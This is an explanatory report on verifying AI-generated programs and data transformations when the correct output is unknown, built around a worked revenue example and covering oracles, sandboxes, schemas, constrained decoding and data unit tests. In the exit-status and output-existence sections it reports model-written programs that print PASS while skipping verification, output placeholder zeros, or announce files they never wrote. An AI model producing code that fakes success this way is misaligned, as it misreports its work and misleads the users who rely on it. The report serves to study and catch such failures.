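# Checking AI-generated code and data transformations by running them when the correct output is unknown

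## The problem of checking a program without a known right answer

Large language models can write a program from a description in ordinary language. People use them both to build whole applications and to write small data transformations, which are programs that turn one or more tables into a new one, for example by merging two tables or totalling sales by customer. They then have to check whether the program is right. They can easily run it, but judging the output is hard when nobody knows what it should have been. Software testers had worked on this problem for decades before language models existed.

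Patel and Hierons, in their survey of the testing literature, describe an ordinary test. The tester chooses an input, works out what a correct program would return for it, runs the program, and compares the two results. Any discrepancy counts as a fault. For a function that sorts lists, a tester might choose the list 3, 1, 2 and write down 1, 2, 3 as the expected answer. The answer written down in advance is the *reference output*. Without it, the tester can still run the program and see whether it crashes, but has nothing to compare the output with, so a wrong number could go unnoticed.

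In this report, the *request* is the natural-language description of what the program should do. A *candidate* is a program that a model has generated for the request. A model can generate many candidates for one request. An *oracle* is anything that can determine whether a program's output is correct for a given input, such as a reference output, a trusted second program, or a person who knows the answer. A *partial oracle* can show that some outputs are wrong but not that any output is right.

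### An example: March revenue for three customers

Suppose a shop asks for March revenue per customer, with one row per customer and refunds deducted in the month of the order. The shop has three customers, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and keeps its orders and refunds in separate tables.

| Order | Customer | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2 March | 100 |
| 102 | 1 | 20 March | 50 |
| 103 | 2 | 11 March | 80 |
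| 104 | 2 | 1 April | 40 |

| Refund on order | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 March | 20 |
| 101 | 3 April | 10 |

Order 104 is from April, so it doesn't count. Both refunds on order 101 count against March, even the one the shop paid in April, because the order dates from March. Customer 1 therefore brought in 100 + 50 − 20 − 10 = 120, customer 2 brought in 80, and customer 3, who has never ordered anything, brought in 0.

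A model has written four candidates for this request.

| Candidate | What it does | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds up the refunds on each order, then subtracts them | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| B | Joins orders to refunds before summing | 220 | 80 | 0 |
| C | Works like A but drops customers without orders | 120 | 80 | no row |
| D | Ignores refunds | 150 | 80 | 0 |

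Candidate B contains a common mistake with joins. A join pairs each row of one table with every row of another table that has the same key, here the order number. Order 101 has two refunds, so the join produces two rows for it, each with the full 100. B keeps orders without refunds and customers without orders, and fills the missing values with blanks.

| Customer | Order | Order amount | Refund | Amount less refund |
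|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 102 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 2 | 103 | 80 | – | 80 |
| 3 | – | – | – | 0 |

The three rows for customer 1 add up to 220. Candidate B deducts both refunds correctly but counts order 101 twice, which adds an extra 100. Candidate A avoids this by first combining the two refunds into a single row of 30, so order 101 matches only one row.

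All four candidates run to the end and print a tidy table. B, C and D each produce a *silent error*, a wrong output from a program that ran without reporting any failure. They are still correct on much other data. B's totals are correct when no order has more than one refund, C is correct for a month in which every customer bought something, and D is correct for a month whose orders led to no refunds. A tester who happened to pick a month that met all three conditions would see four identical tables.

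The reader knows that A is right. Someone holding only the request, the shop's data and the four programs does not.

### Accepting wrong programs and rejecting right ones

A check makes a *false accept* when a wrong program passes it, and a *false reject* when a correct program fails it. If the check is that the output has exactly one row for each customer, C correctly fails and A, B and D pass, but B and D are false accepts. If the check is that every revenue figure is above zero, A, B and D fail because they report zero revenue for customer 3. A is a false reject, and C, the only program that passes, is a false accept. Someone who forgot about inactive customers might still think this check was sensible.

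Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, borrows the names "miss" and "false alarm" from decision theory for these two errors. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, put them into logic. Write *o(t, p)* when oracle *o* passes program *p* on test *t*, and *corr(t, p, s)* when the behaviour of *p* on that test really does satisfy the specification *s*. Then

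- the oracle is *complete* if *corr(t, p, s)* ⇒ *o(t, p)*, so that it makes no false rejects;
- the oracle is *sound* if *o(t, p)* ⇒ *corr(t, p, s)*, so that it makes no false accepts.

An oracle with both properties is *perfect*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) use the same two definitions, with a "ground truth" oracle in place of *corr*. They say that nobody can know the ground truth except in the most trivial cases.

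Completeness is easy to achieve on its own, because an oracle that passes every program is complete. Staats and colleagues identified this as a weakness in the older framework they were revising. An oracle can still be incomplete if it is too precise: their example expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the program's purpose. Soundness is much rarer, because most oracles check only some of a program's outputs, or part of its stored data, and miss errors elsewhere. The one-row-per-customer check is a typical useful partial oracle. It never rejects a correct program for this request, and its failures are informative, but a program that passes could still be wrong in almost any other way.

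Even checking against a reference output is imperfect. Kaner, who credits the point to the tester Doug Hoffman, imagines a program that adds 2 and 2 and prints 4 after ten hours. Comparing its output with the expected 4 would not reveal the delay. A tester without a reference output has therefore lost the best of several imperfect checks, and the remaining ones differ from it only in degree.

### From Howden's term to the 2015 survey

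William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. Within a few years, Elaine Weyuker disputed the assumption that testers normally have one in *On Testing Nontestable Programs*. According to Kaner, she argued that an oracle is seldom attainable in practice and may not exist at all. She had in mind programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". The March revenue program is an example, because a shop that already had the figures would not need it.

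Weyuker and a colleague, Davis, proposed the *pseudo-oracle*, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in a different programming language, so that the tester can compare the two outputs. Weyuker also observed that a tester can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. The testing site DevelopSense gives the example of the cosine function, whose values all lie between −1 and 1, so a program that gives 4.2 for the cosine of 72 is wrong. Practitioners took little notice at the time. According to Kaner, they began to do so after a conference talk by Hoffman in 1998.

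Academic interest in the problem grew steadily. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, covered *specified* oracles, which judge a program against a formal specification. Another 245 covered *derived* oracles, which testers build from other material, such as documentation, an earlier version, a second implementation, or relations that must hold between several runs of the same program. A further 76 covered *implicit* oracles, which rely on general knowledge that certain events, especially crashes, are nearly always faults. The remaining 56 covered ways to reduce the work of a person who has to judge the output because no automatic oracle exists.

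A request to a language model fits awkwardly into this scheme. It describes the intended behaviour, but in natural language, which Barr and colleagues regard as partial and ambiguous compared with a formal specification. They say testers should still make use of natural language because developers are much more likely to write it than formal specifications.

### Why model-written code makes the problem acute

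Before language models, the person who judged a program had usually written it or worked beside someone who had, and the team wrote tests before the code or along with it. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes how language models changed this. The code they generate looks plausible. Experienced developers use models to save time and skip the testing as well. A new group of users has little programming experience, relies heavily on the model and trusts its answers too much. Such a user may be able to say what "revenue" means in the shop but have no way to notice that a join has duplicated an order.

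A program can run without crashing and still be wrong. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "oracle gap" for this problem in simulations, where the code is valid and passes every execution-based check but the simulated objects behave in physically impossible ways. Candidate B has the same kind of problem in bookkeeping.

A model can write the missing tests as well as the code, but the tests may repeat the code's errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes earlier experiments on single functions in which models generated tests from faulty code. The tests inherited the faults, and their error detection rate fell from 25% to about 14%. Tambon and Papadakis give an example of how this happens. They gave a model the rules of a coin game between Alice and Bob, along with a faulty program for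 predicting the winner, and asked whether the program was correct. Under the rules, Alice moves first and should win the game in question. The model followed the code, named Bob as the winner, and approved the program.

### Where a verdict can get its authority

Without a reference output, a verdict of "correct" needs some other justification. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model writes an oracle or acts as one, and organises the review around what a person would cite to defend a pass or a fail. It distinguishes seven possible sources of justification. The table shows how many studies rely mainly on each source and how each applies to the March example.

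| Source of authority | What one would point to | In the March example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written description of the intended behaviour | The words "one row per customer" count against C | 35 |
| Current implementation | The code itself or its existing tests | A test records B's 220 as the expected value, and B passes | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | A model looks at 220 and finds it plausible or implausible | 17 |
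| A person | Criteria that someone supplies for this one judgement | The shop's accountant knows roughly what customer 1 spends | 7 |
| Another implementation | A separate program for the same job | A and B disagree about customer 1 | 5 |
| An earlier version | The program's previous behaviour | Last year's revenue script, if there was one | 2 |
| General signs of failure | A crash or malformed output | Nothing: all four candidates finish and print a table | 0 |

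The zero in the last row is partly due to the review's scope, since detecting a crash doesn't require a language model. Four of the studies use signs such as crashes as secondary evidence.

Mughal and Bilal distinguish the source of a verdict from its form (such as an assertion or an expected value) and from the mechanism that computes it. Two assertions can look the same even though one encodes a sentence of the request and the other a guess. The label "LLM-as-a-judge" likewise names only a mechanism, because a model's verdict on 220 may be based on the written request or only on the model's own sense that the number is odd. The classification depends on whether there is a description of the intended behaviour that somebody can inspect, not on who wrote it, so a rule that the model itself wrote can count as a specification. That seems generous, given how easily a model can write a wrong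 rule, though a written rule at least gives the user something to dispute.

Just over half of the studies, 42 of the 83, reach their verdicts without any specification, though Mughal and Bilal calculate that four overlooked studies could turn this majority into a minority. The weak basis of many oracles matters more than the exact count. An oracle that treats the current implementation as correct cannot detect a fault already in it, because the implementation is being compared with itself. Another implementation helps to the extent that it is independent. A separately developed reference program is the most independent, a comparison of existing programs is less so, and a consensus among programs generated by one model is the least. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) does not treat agreement within a panel of accepted programs as proof of correctness,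 because the programs may share a hidden defect.

Proponents of this ranking of sources admit that it is a conceptual argument, and no one has measured error rates that would confirm it. A defective specification can deserve less trust than a well-tested program. The reviewed studies offer limited help because 52 of them assess an oracle by comparing it with a known one, and only 13 plant faults in a program to see whether the oracle catches them. Among reported correctness failures, weak or missing assertions appear in 38 studies and over-strict ones in 11. These figures count mentions, so they don't measure how often either error occurs, but they suggest that researchers encounter false accepts more often than false rejects.

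For a user with a fresh request and no earlier program, most rows of the table are empty. Tambon and Papadakis start from this case and trust only the request. Their method runs the candidate on inputs that a model has derived from the request, then shows a model the request, the input and the output, but not the code. On programming-contest problems, this improved the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of how well verdicts match the truth, by up to 39% over a model that read the request and the code without running anything. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of hiding the code from the effect of showing real outputs.

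The written request may itself differ from what the user really needs, which Staats and colleagues call the ideal specification, *s*. If the shop's accountant in fact books refunds on the day of payment, the right figure for customer 1 is 130. Candidate A is then wrong even though it follows the request exactly, and a check based only on the request will pass it.

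## Running the program and checking the form of its output

The easiest way to learn something about a candidate is to run it and look at its output before checking whether the values are right. The tester first isolates the program and limits its time and memory, then runs it, reads its exit status and any exceptions, confirms that the promised output exists, and compares its form with a schema. A failure at any of these steps often indicates a real fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the program is correct. All four of the March candidates pass.

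### Isolating the program

A generated program may delete files, send data elsewhere or never stop, and often nobody has read it. The tester therefore runs it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the program can access and how many resources it can use. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a typical sandbox, in which each program starts in a fresh container with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and no network access. The host stops the program after 45 seconds and rejects any output larger than 262,144 bytes. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) also intercepts the program's requests to the operating system and allows only those on a list for the program's language.

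Some data transformations need a database or a web service, so the tester can't isolate them completely. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs that answer questions with data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The programs could contact only the official Eurostat address and could not access the credential Necula used to call the model. For the shop, a read-only copy of the orders and refunds would similarly limit the program's access.

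Any of these restrictions can cause a false reject. Necula's set-up included a static checker, which scans code for forbidden operations before the code runs. The checker rejected programs that imported `sys`, a standard Python module, and this alone ended 15 of the 90 runs in one condition. Time limits can also reject a program that is correct but slow. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) rerun the program on smaller inputs after a timeout, by default up to five times. Recording why a run failed also helps. The SageMath sandbox distinguishes an exception in the generated code, a crash, a timeout and a failure to start the container. A failure to start the container is not evidence against the program.

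### Reading the exit status

When a program ends, it returns a number called its *exit status* to the operating system. By convention, zero means success and anything else means failure. A Python program that raises an exception it doesn't handle, for example by referring to a missing column, returns a non-zero status and prints where the problem occurred. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026), which generates queries in the database language SQL, similarly sorts its runs into clean results, empty results, runtime errors and timeouts.

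The exit status reflects only how the program ended. Code that catches every exception and continues will exit with status zero even if it has done none of its work.

Shen and colleagues estimated how many wrong programs pass this kind of check. They used three models and two translation systems to translate 30 scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing parallel code. Their acceptance rule required a translation to compile, exit with status zero and print no word that signals failure. Nine of the 1,008 runs produced no finished program. Of the other 999, about 700 passed. A language model then examined all 999 under stricter rules, using the original program and the outputs, and judged 117 of the accepted translations wrong, or about one in six.

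| Fault in the accepted program | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder in place of the real computation | 31 | The program only fills its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | Values in an image are off by as much as 255 |
| Verification skipped | 25 | The program prints PASS without comparing anything |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code always uses 0.3, although the test supplies 0.001 |
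| Indexing or memory error | 9 | The program ignores an image's channels |
| Random numbers seeded wrongly | 4 | One seed per thread, where each element needs its own |
| Computation never ran | 2 | The reported running time is not a number |
| Other | 6 | – |

The skipped verifications show a weakness of checking for failure words. The original program in that example compares its result with a reference. A translation that leaves out the comparison can never print FAIL, so it passes more easily than one that keeps the comparison but has a small error.

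The figure of 117 depends on the judgement of the verifier, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the three translating models. Some of the 117 may be correct programs that it misjudged. It overturned none of the original rejections, but it had been instructed to fail any program whose output was empty or showed any sign of failure, so it had little freedom to overturn them.

### Confirming that the output exists

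A program can also report success without writing its output. Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, used models to prepare data and write code for machine learning on small devices. Some of the generated scripts loaded a dataset, analysed it, printed a success message and gave the path of a new file they had never written. The error appeared only when the next program tried to open the file. Morabito and Wu recommend checking at run time that output files exist. The tester should start with an empty output folder, because the check would also accept a file left over from an earlier run.

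*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, counts a delivery failure when any required file is missing or empty. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) separates three cases in its classification of agent failures: the agent never wrote the output, wrote the right content in the wrong place, or used the wrong format. Moving a file can fix the second case, so discarding the program would be wasteful.

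Empty results are harder to judge. A file of zero bytes is almost certainly a fault, but a table with column headings and no rows may be the right answer. Suppose the shop asks which customers brought in more than 200 in March, and none did. A program that calculates revenue like candidate A correctly returns an empty table, while one that calculates it like candidate B wrongly returns customer 1, with 220. A rule against empty results would reject the correct program and accept the wrong one.

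Several systems that turn questions into SQL use some form of this rule. When *SIRIUS-SQL* tries to repair a query that returned nothing, it accepts the new version only if that version returns rows. *MCI-SQL* (2026) tells the model to look for an error and "return valid results". *Memo-SQL* (2026) criticises a rival system, Alpha-SQL, for discarding every candidate query that returns an empty result. Its example is a search for big spenders in a newly launched service, where a correct query may well find nobody.

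Suspicion of empty results does have some basis. *LLMSQL* (2025) re-examined WikiSQL, an older collection of questions and queries, and found that 49.25% of the queries returned no records. Many failed because a name was capitalized differently in the query and the table. An empty result is therefore a good reason to check a program again, but not to reject it automatically. The original March request is an exception, where an empty result must be wrong because the request requires one row per customer and the shop has customers.

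### Checking the output against a schema

A *schema* specifies the required form of an output. For a table, it lists the columns and gives each one's type, whether it may contain blanks, and whether its values must be unique. The schema for the March request is short.

| Column | Type | May be blank | Must be unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| customer | whole number | no | yes |
| revenue | number | no | no |

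Many programs exchange data as JSON, a text format in which objects with named fields can contain lists and further objects. A JSON schema describes each level of this nesting. If the March program returned JSON, the schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "array",
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["customer", "revenue"],
    "properties": {
      "customer": {"type": "integer"},
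      "revenue": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The output must be a list of objects, each with a whole number for the customer, a number for the revenue and no other fields. A blank revenue fails because it is not a number. This version is slightly weaker than the table's schema because JSON Schema, the standard language for such descriptions, can forbid identical objects in a list but has no built-in rule against two objects with the same customer number and different revenues.

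Candidates A, B, C and D all satisfy both schemas. B's 220 and D's 150 are wrong (the correct value is 120), but both are numbers. C has only two rows, but both are well formed, and no customer appears twice. Catching C's error requires comparing its output with the shop's list of customers, which is a check on content. The schema would still catch other mistakes. If B had omitted its final sum, it would have listed customer 1 three times and failed the uniqueness rule. A program that left customer 3's revenue blank would also fail.

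A schema can easily be looser than its author intended. Without the `required` line above, an object with no fields would pass. In one task from *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), a model had to call two functions, one to search the web and one to send an email. The schema required at least one call, so a response with only the search passed. Another model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", and this also passed.

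Converting types before checking them can hide errors. Some validation libraries turn the text "120" into the number 120 by default and then report that the type is correct. This is harmless for "120", but "1.200" means twelve hundred in much of Europe, and the conversion usually turns it into 1.2. Customer codes such as "0012" and "012" both become 12. A strict check that rejects text in a number column catches these cases, but it also rejects some outputs whose values are fine.

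Conversely, a check can reject correct output when it enforces a form that the request never mentioned. Necula first ran the Eurostat experiment with instructions that didn't state the field name for countries in a ranking, or whether to give units as codes or in words. The model's programs named the country field `geo`, but the evaluation accepted only `code`. After Necula added the missing instructions and reran the experiment, the share of fully correct answers in one condition rose from 53.3% to 76.7%. Rescoring the old answers with a more lenient rule for the field name gave 74.4%, so nearly half of the apparent errors had been false rejects. These false rejects changed whether one of the study's main comparisons was statistically significant.

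### Forcing valid form during generation

A model can also be prevented from writing badly formed output in the first place. Language models write in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and draw each one from a probability distribution over their whole vocabulary. *Constrained decoding* removes the tokens that would break the required form. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the procedure. Software first converts the schema into a grammar. After every token it works out which tokens could legally come next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If *p(t)* is the model's probability for token *t*, and *M* is the set of permitted tokens, the next token comes from the distribution

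*p′(t)* = *p(t)* / Σ*ᵤ*∈*M* *p(u)* for *t* in *M*, and *p′(t)* = 0 otherwise.

The March schema allows a digit but not a quotation mark after `"revenue":`, so the model can't write the revenue as text.

OpenAI reported that training alone brought its model to 93% on a test of complicated schemas, and that adding the constraint brought it to 100%. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, a response can still miss the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit, and the feature supports only part of JSON Schema. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that matching the schema doesn't guarantee that the output is correct in meaning.

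Constrained decoding applies to the program the model writes but not to the output the program prints, so the tester still has to validate that output after the run. Necula used constrained decoding to make every reply contain Python code, a dataset code and a short rationale. When run, the programs had to print a JSON object, but in the condition with the least information, 13 of 90 runs printed something else. Constrained decoding is more directly useful when the model supplies the values itself, for example when it extracts them from a document or fills in the arguments of a function call.

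Even there, masking can distort the values. It checks only whether the next token is legal and ignores what must follow. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which masking produces the string 00000 with probability 1/2 when the correct probability is 1/17. These numbers would arise, for example, if a model gave all strings of five binary digits equal probability and the grammar allowed only 00000 and the sixteen strings beginning with 1. Each of the 17 legal strings should be equally likely, but the model picks 0 as its first digit half the time, and the grammar then forces four more zeros.

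In experiments on small models, constrained decoding has produced both gains and losses. Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks, and constrained decoding brought all of them to 100% valid output, from as little as 78.6%. The values improved too, because several errors had been errors of type, such as a price written as the text "4.98". Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models on tasks that included arithmetic and logic. Valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate calendar task, all outputs were valid with or without the constraint, but the share of correct ones dropped from 91.5% to 48.0% with it. In nearly all the failures, only the duration was wrong, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Ray suggests that a rigid form deprives a small model of the room it needs to work out its answer, and recommends letting the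 model reason freely before it fills in the form.

Any gain seems to depend on how many errors of form the model already makes. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the constraint raised one model's rate of valid function calls by 15.5 percentage points but its rate of correct calls by only 5.5 points. It changed nothing for two models that already wrote valid calls every time.

### How often valid output contains wrong values

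Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured the gap between form and content in the output of 21 models. In each task, a model received a source text and a question, and had to give its answer in the form set by a JSON schema. Wikipedia passages were the source for 5,000 tasks, scanned documents for 209 and recorded meetings for 115. The models received the documents and meetings as transcripts, so the benchmark didn't test their ability to read images or understand speech. People wrote the correct answers with help from a model.

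The main measure, value accuracy, is the number of fields that exactly match the correct answer, divided by the number of fields in that answer. A response that fails the schema scores zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score. Its output satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but its value accuracy was 79.8%, and, excluding the meetings, only 46.9% of its responses were correct in every field. Schema failures can explain less than one percentage point of the roughly 20 points it lost in value accuracy. The best value accuracy of any model was 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. In one meeting, the speakers described a target market aged 15 to 35, and a model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema would catch.

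These scores probably overstate the errors. Exact matching counts "First of December" as wrong when the expected answer is "December 1st", and it penalises a list with the right items in a different order. Singh and colleagues also switched reasoning off where they could and set it to the minimum elsewhere, so the results don't show how the models perform with more reasoning. The researchers work for JigsawStack, which sells Interfaze-Beta, the model that came sixth in the comparison.

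Most of the benchmark gave the schema to the model as an instruction and didn't enforce it. In a smaller test with three models on the meetings, enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.007 and +0.033. GPT-5.4's rate of valid output fell from 0.869 to 0.808. Responses that hit the benchmark's length limit could have caused this drop.

The Eurostat experiment measures the same gap for programs. Necula counted the silent errors among outputs from programs that had run successfully and satisfied the schema. When the model had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 46 of 71 such outputs were wrong. In 39 of the 46, the program had selected the wrong part of the data, such as the wrong category or unit code. Giving the model a description of the dataset's codes and their meanings reduced these selection errors to 4 and the overall rate of silent errors from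 65% to 33%. When the model was also allowed up to three attempts per question, about one in five well-formed answers was still wrong.

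## Checking the content of transformed data

To catch the errors that a schema misses, the tester needs rules about how the values relate to each other, to the input tables and to earlier results. *SynthCorp* (2026), for example, is a platform where models turn descriptions of business events into programs that generate company data. Its six smaller datasets passed all nine automatic checks of structure. But errors of meaning remained where a program had to keep several columns, rows or tables consistent, and 3.6% of the programs' operations broke the rules declared for them.

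### Rules that need no correct output

The simplest rule concerns the number of rows before and after a join. The shop has three March orders. Attaching refunds to them shouldn't create new orders, so the table should still have three rows afterwards. Candidate A passes, but candidate B ends up with four rows for the three orders. (The fifth row in its joined table belongs to customer 3, who has no orders.)

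An unchanged count can still hide an error. An inner join, which drops rows without a partner, may lose as many rows as it duplicates. If three orders had two, one and no refunds, an inner join would produce 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 rows, with one order duplicated and another missing. It is safer to check that the key is still unique. The following query lists every order number that appears more than once in the joined table:

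```sql
SELECT order_no, COUNT(*)
FROM joined
GROUP BY order_no
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

For candidate B, it returns order 101 with a count of 2. The tester has to run it after the join with refunds but before B sums the duplicated rows, because the final table has one row per customer and passes a uniqueness check. Data engineers call a table's level of detail its *grain*. The intended grain here is one row per order after the join and one row per customer at the end.

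A coverage check compares the output with a list of what it should contain, here the shop's customers, and so catches candidate C. Comparing the individual customer numbers is better than comparing the counts, because it shows which customer is missing. It also catches a program that drops customer 3 and adds a nonexistent customer 4, which leaves the count unchanged.

The limits for a range check can come from the input tables. Refunds only reduce revenue, so no customer can bring in more than the sum of their March orders, which is 150 for customer 1. Candidate B's 220 exceeds this limit, while D's 150 equals it and passes. A fixed limit such as 10,000 would catch neither.

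The share of blank values in a column, or *null rate*, is most useful after a join, because blanks show which rows had no match. Two of the three March orders had no refund, so a null rate of two thirds is normal for the refund amounts. But if the refunds table stored order numbers as text with a leading zero, no refund would match, and candidate A, whose logic is correct, would print D's figures. The null rate would then be 100%, which would reveal the mismatch.

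The tester can also compare the output with past runs, if there are any. A sudden jump in revenue is a reason to look again, although a successful promotion could explain it. This comparison can miss an error that was present in every past run. If B had produced the shop's reports for a year, its inflated totals would look normal, and the first report from A would look like a collapse in sales.

### Control totals and double counting

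A *control total* is a figure for the whole table that the tester calculates by a different method from the code being tested. The shop's March orders add up to 100 + 50 + 80 = 230, and the refunds on those orders add up to 20 + 10 = 30, so the revenue column should total 200, however it is divided among the customers. The tester adds up the orders and refunds separately, including only refunds whose order number is on the March list. This calculation can't duplicate an order because it never joins the two tables.

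| Check | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row for every customer | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Order numbers unique after joining refunds | pass | **fail** | pass | no such join |
| Revenue no higher than the customer's March orders | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Revenue column totals 200 | pass | **fail** (300) | pass | **fail** (230) |

C passes the control total because the row it leaves out would have been zero. The coverage check and the control total together eliminate every candidate except A.

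Neither check would detect a program that swapped customer 1's 120 and customer 2's 80. A control total for each customer would, but as the control covers more of the request, it becomes more like a second program, with its own mistakes. Even the simple control total can be wrong. If its author selects refunds by refund date, the control deducts only the 20 paid in March, giving 210, and A is rejected. If one model writes both the program and the control and leaves out refunds in both, D's total of 230 matches the control total and D passes.

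A control total also doesn't locate the error. *Grain Theory* (2026), a formal treatment of mistakes in the level of detail, criticizes reconciliation against a source system because it shows that a total is wrong, often months later, but not which join caused it. The tester can inspect every join in a small transformation, and can narrow the search in a long pipeline by checking uniqueness after each join.

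Double counting is easy to miss in testing because it depends on the data. Suppose order *i* has the amount *aᵢ* and *kᵢ* refunds that add up to *rᵢ*. Its correct contribution to revenue is *aᵢ* − *rᵢ*. B's join makes one copy of the order for each refund, and keeps a single copy if there are none, so B counts max(*kᵢ*, 1) · *aᵢ* − *rᵢ*. Over the whole table, B overstates revenue by

Σ*ᵢ* max(*kᵢ* − 1, 0) · *aᵢ*.

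Order 101 adds (2 − 1) × 100 = 100 to this sum, which is the whole difference between 300 and 200. When no order has more than one refund, every term is zero and B's output is identical to A's. No check on the output, including a control total, can distinguish the two programs on such data.

Data engineers call this kind of error a *fan trap*. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) gives the example of a customer with three order lines and four shipments. A query that joins the two tables on the customer produces twelve rows, so it counts revenue four times and shipped units three times. With one order line and one shipment, the query produces one row and both totals are right. Small test samples often contain only simple cases like this, so a sample for the shop should include an order with at least two refunds, even if the tester has to add one.

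### Data unit tests and the models that write them

Companies that receive new data every night can't check each table by hand, so they write rules for the data as *data unit tests*, which run automatically on every new batch. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used open-source tools. Great Expectations is a Python library in which each rule is an "expectation" about the structure or content of the data. Deequ is similar but runs on Apache Spark, a system for processing very large datasets.

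Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, define a data unit test as a set of constraints, *C* = {*c*₁, …, *cₙ*}, that rejects a batch if any one of them fails. They give this example in the syntax of Deequ's Python version:

```python
hasCompleteness("colA", lambda x: x >= 0.99).where("colB > 10")
```

The rule requires at least 99% of rows where `colB` is above 10 to have a value in `colA`. A single failed rule is enough to reject a batch, so each added rule is another chance for a false alarm.

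Deequ can also suggest constraints from a sample, but these may be too loose or too strict. Chen and colleagues illustrate both problems with an invented travel company. The suggested constraints let through a completed booking with no email address, which crashed a program that sent emails to customers. The next night, the constraints blocked a batch partly because it contained guest category 3, which was rare but valid.

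According to *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), the people responsible for data often don't know a new field well enough to write a complete set of rules by hand, and they may have hundreds to maintain. Toolmakers have therefore turned to language models. In April 2026, Rehberger and colleagues found that two of the six tools they compared, Informatica and Ataccama, used models to help write rules. None of the six used a model to check the data directly. By July, *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) reported that Great Expectations and another tool, Soda, also offered help from models, but described the approach as not yet reliable enough.

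Rules written by a model can be baseless. In *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025), Gemma-3-12B proposed rules for datasets it had been shown. One rule requires the normal nucleoli value to be lower than the mitoses value in every row. These columns appear to describe cell samples, and there is no obvious medical reason why one value should always be below the other, so the rule could reject valid data.

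#### Deriving rules from the program

PrismaDV, the system built by Chen and colleagues, bases its rules on the program that will use the data as well as on a sample of the data. It works in several steps:

1. Ordinary software profiles the sample, recording each column's type, share of blanks, approximate number of distinct values and, for numbers, the average.
2. A model determines which columns the program uses, alone or in combination.
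3. For each of them, the model finds the lines of code that depend on the column and describes in plain language what those lines take for granted.
4. The model turns these assumptions into executable constraints.
5. The software discards any constraint that won't run or that the sample violates.

Each constraint stays linked to its assumption and to the lines of code behind it, so an engineer can trace and correct it. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes a case where the model infers three permitted values for a status column. An engineer who knows of a fourth, PENDING, edits the sentence stating the assumption, and the system rewrites the constraint.

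The main experiment used 60 programs and five datasets, and each dataset had 25 deliberately corrupted batches. A corrupted batch could break one program and leave another unaffected. There were 1,500 pairs of program and batch, of which 827 were harmless and 673 harmful.

| Source of the rules | Harmless batches accepted | Harmful batches rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deequ's suggestions | 134 | 560 | 46% |
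| GPT-5 with two worked examples | 191 | 614 | 54% |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 715 | 368 | 72% |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 551 | 533 | 72% |

Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of 77.4% for PrismaDV with GPT-5, more than 26 points above the best rival method. F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged cases are real) with recall (how many of the real cases are flagged). Chen and colleagues describe the score as measuring the detection of harmful batches, but their counts produce 77.4% only if F1 is calculated for detecting *harmless* batches. For harmful batches, the counts give an F1 of about 64%, the same as for GPT-5 with two worked examples. PrismaDV raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 with two worked examples (112 versus 636), but it missed more harmful batches (305, or 45% of them, versus 59).

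Leaving out the analysis of the code's data flow, the written assumptions or the rules on several columns changed the score by less than one point. Much of the gain may therefore come from the final step, which removes rules that the sample violates.

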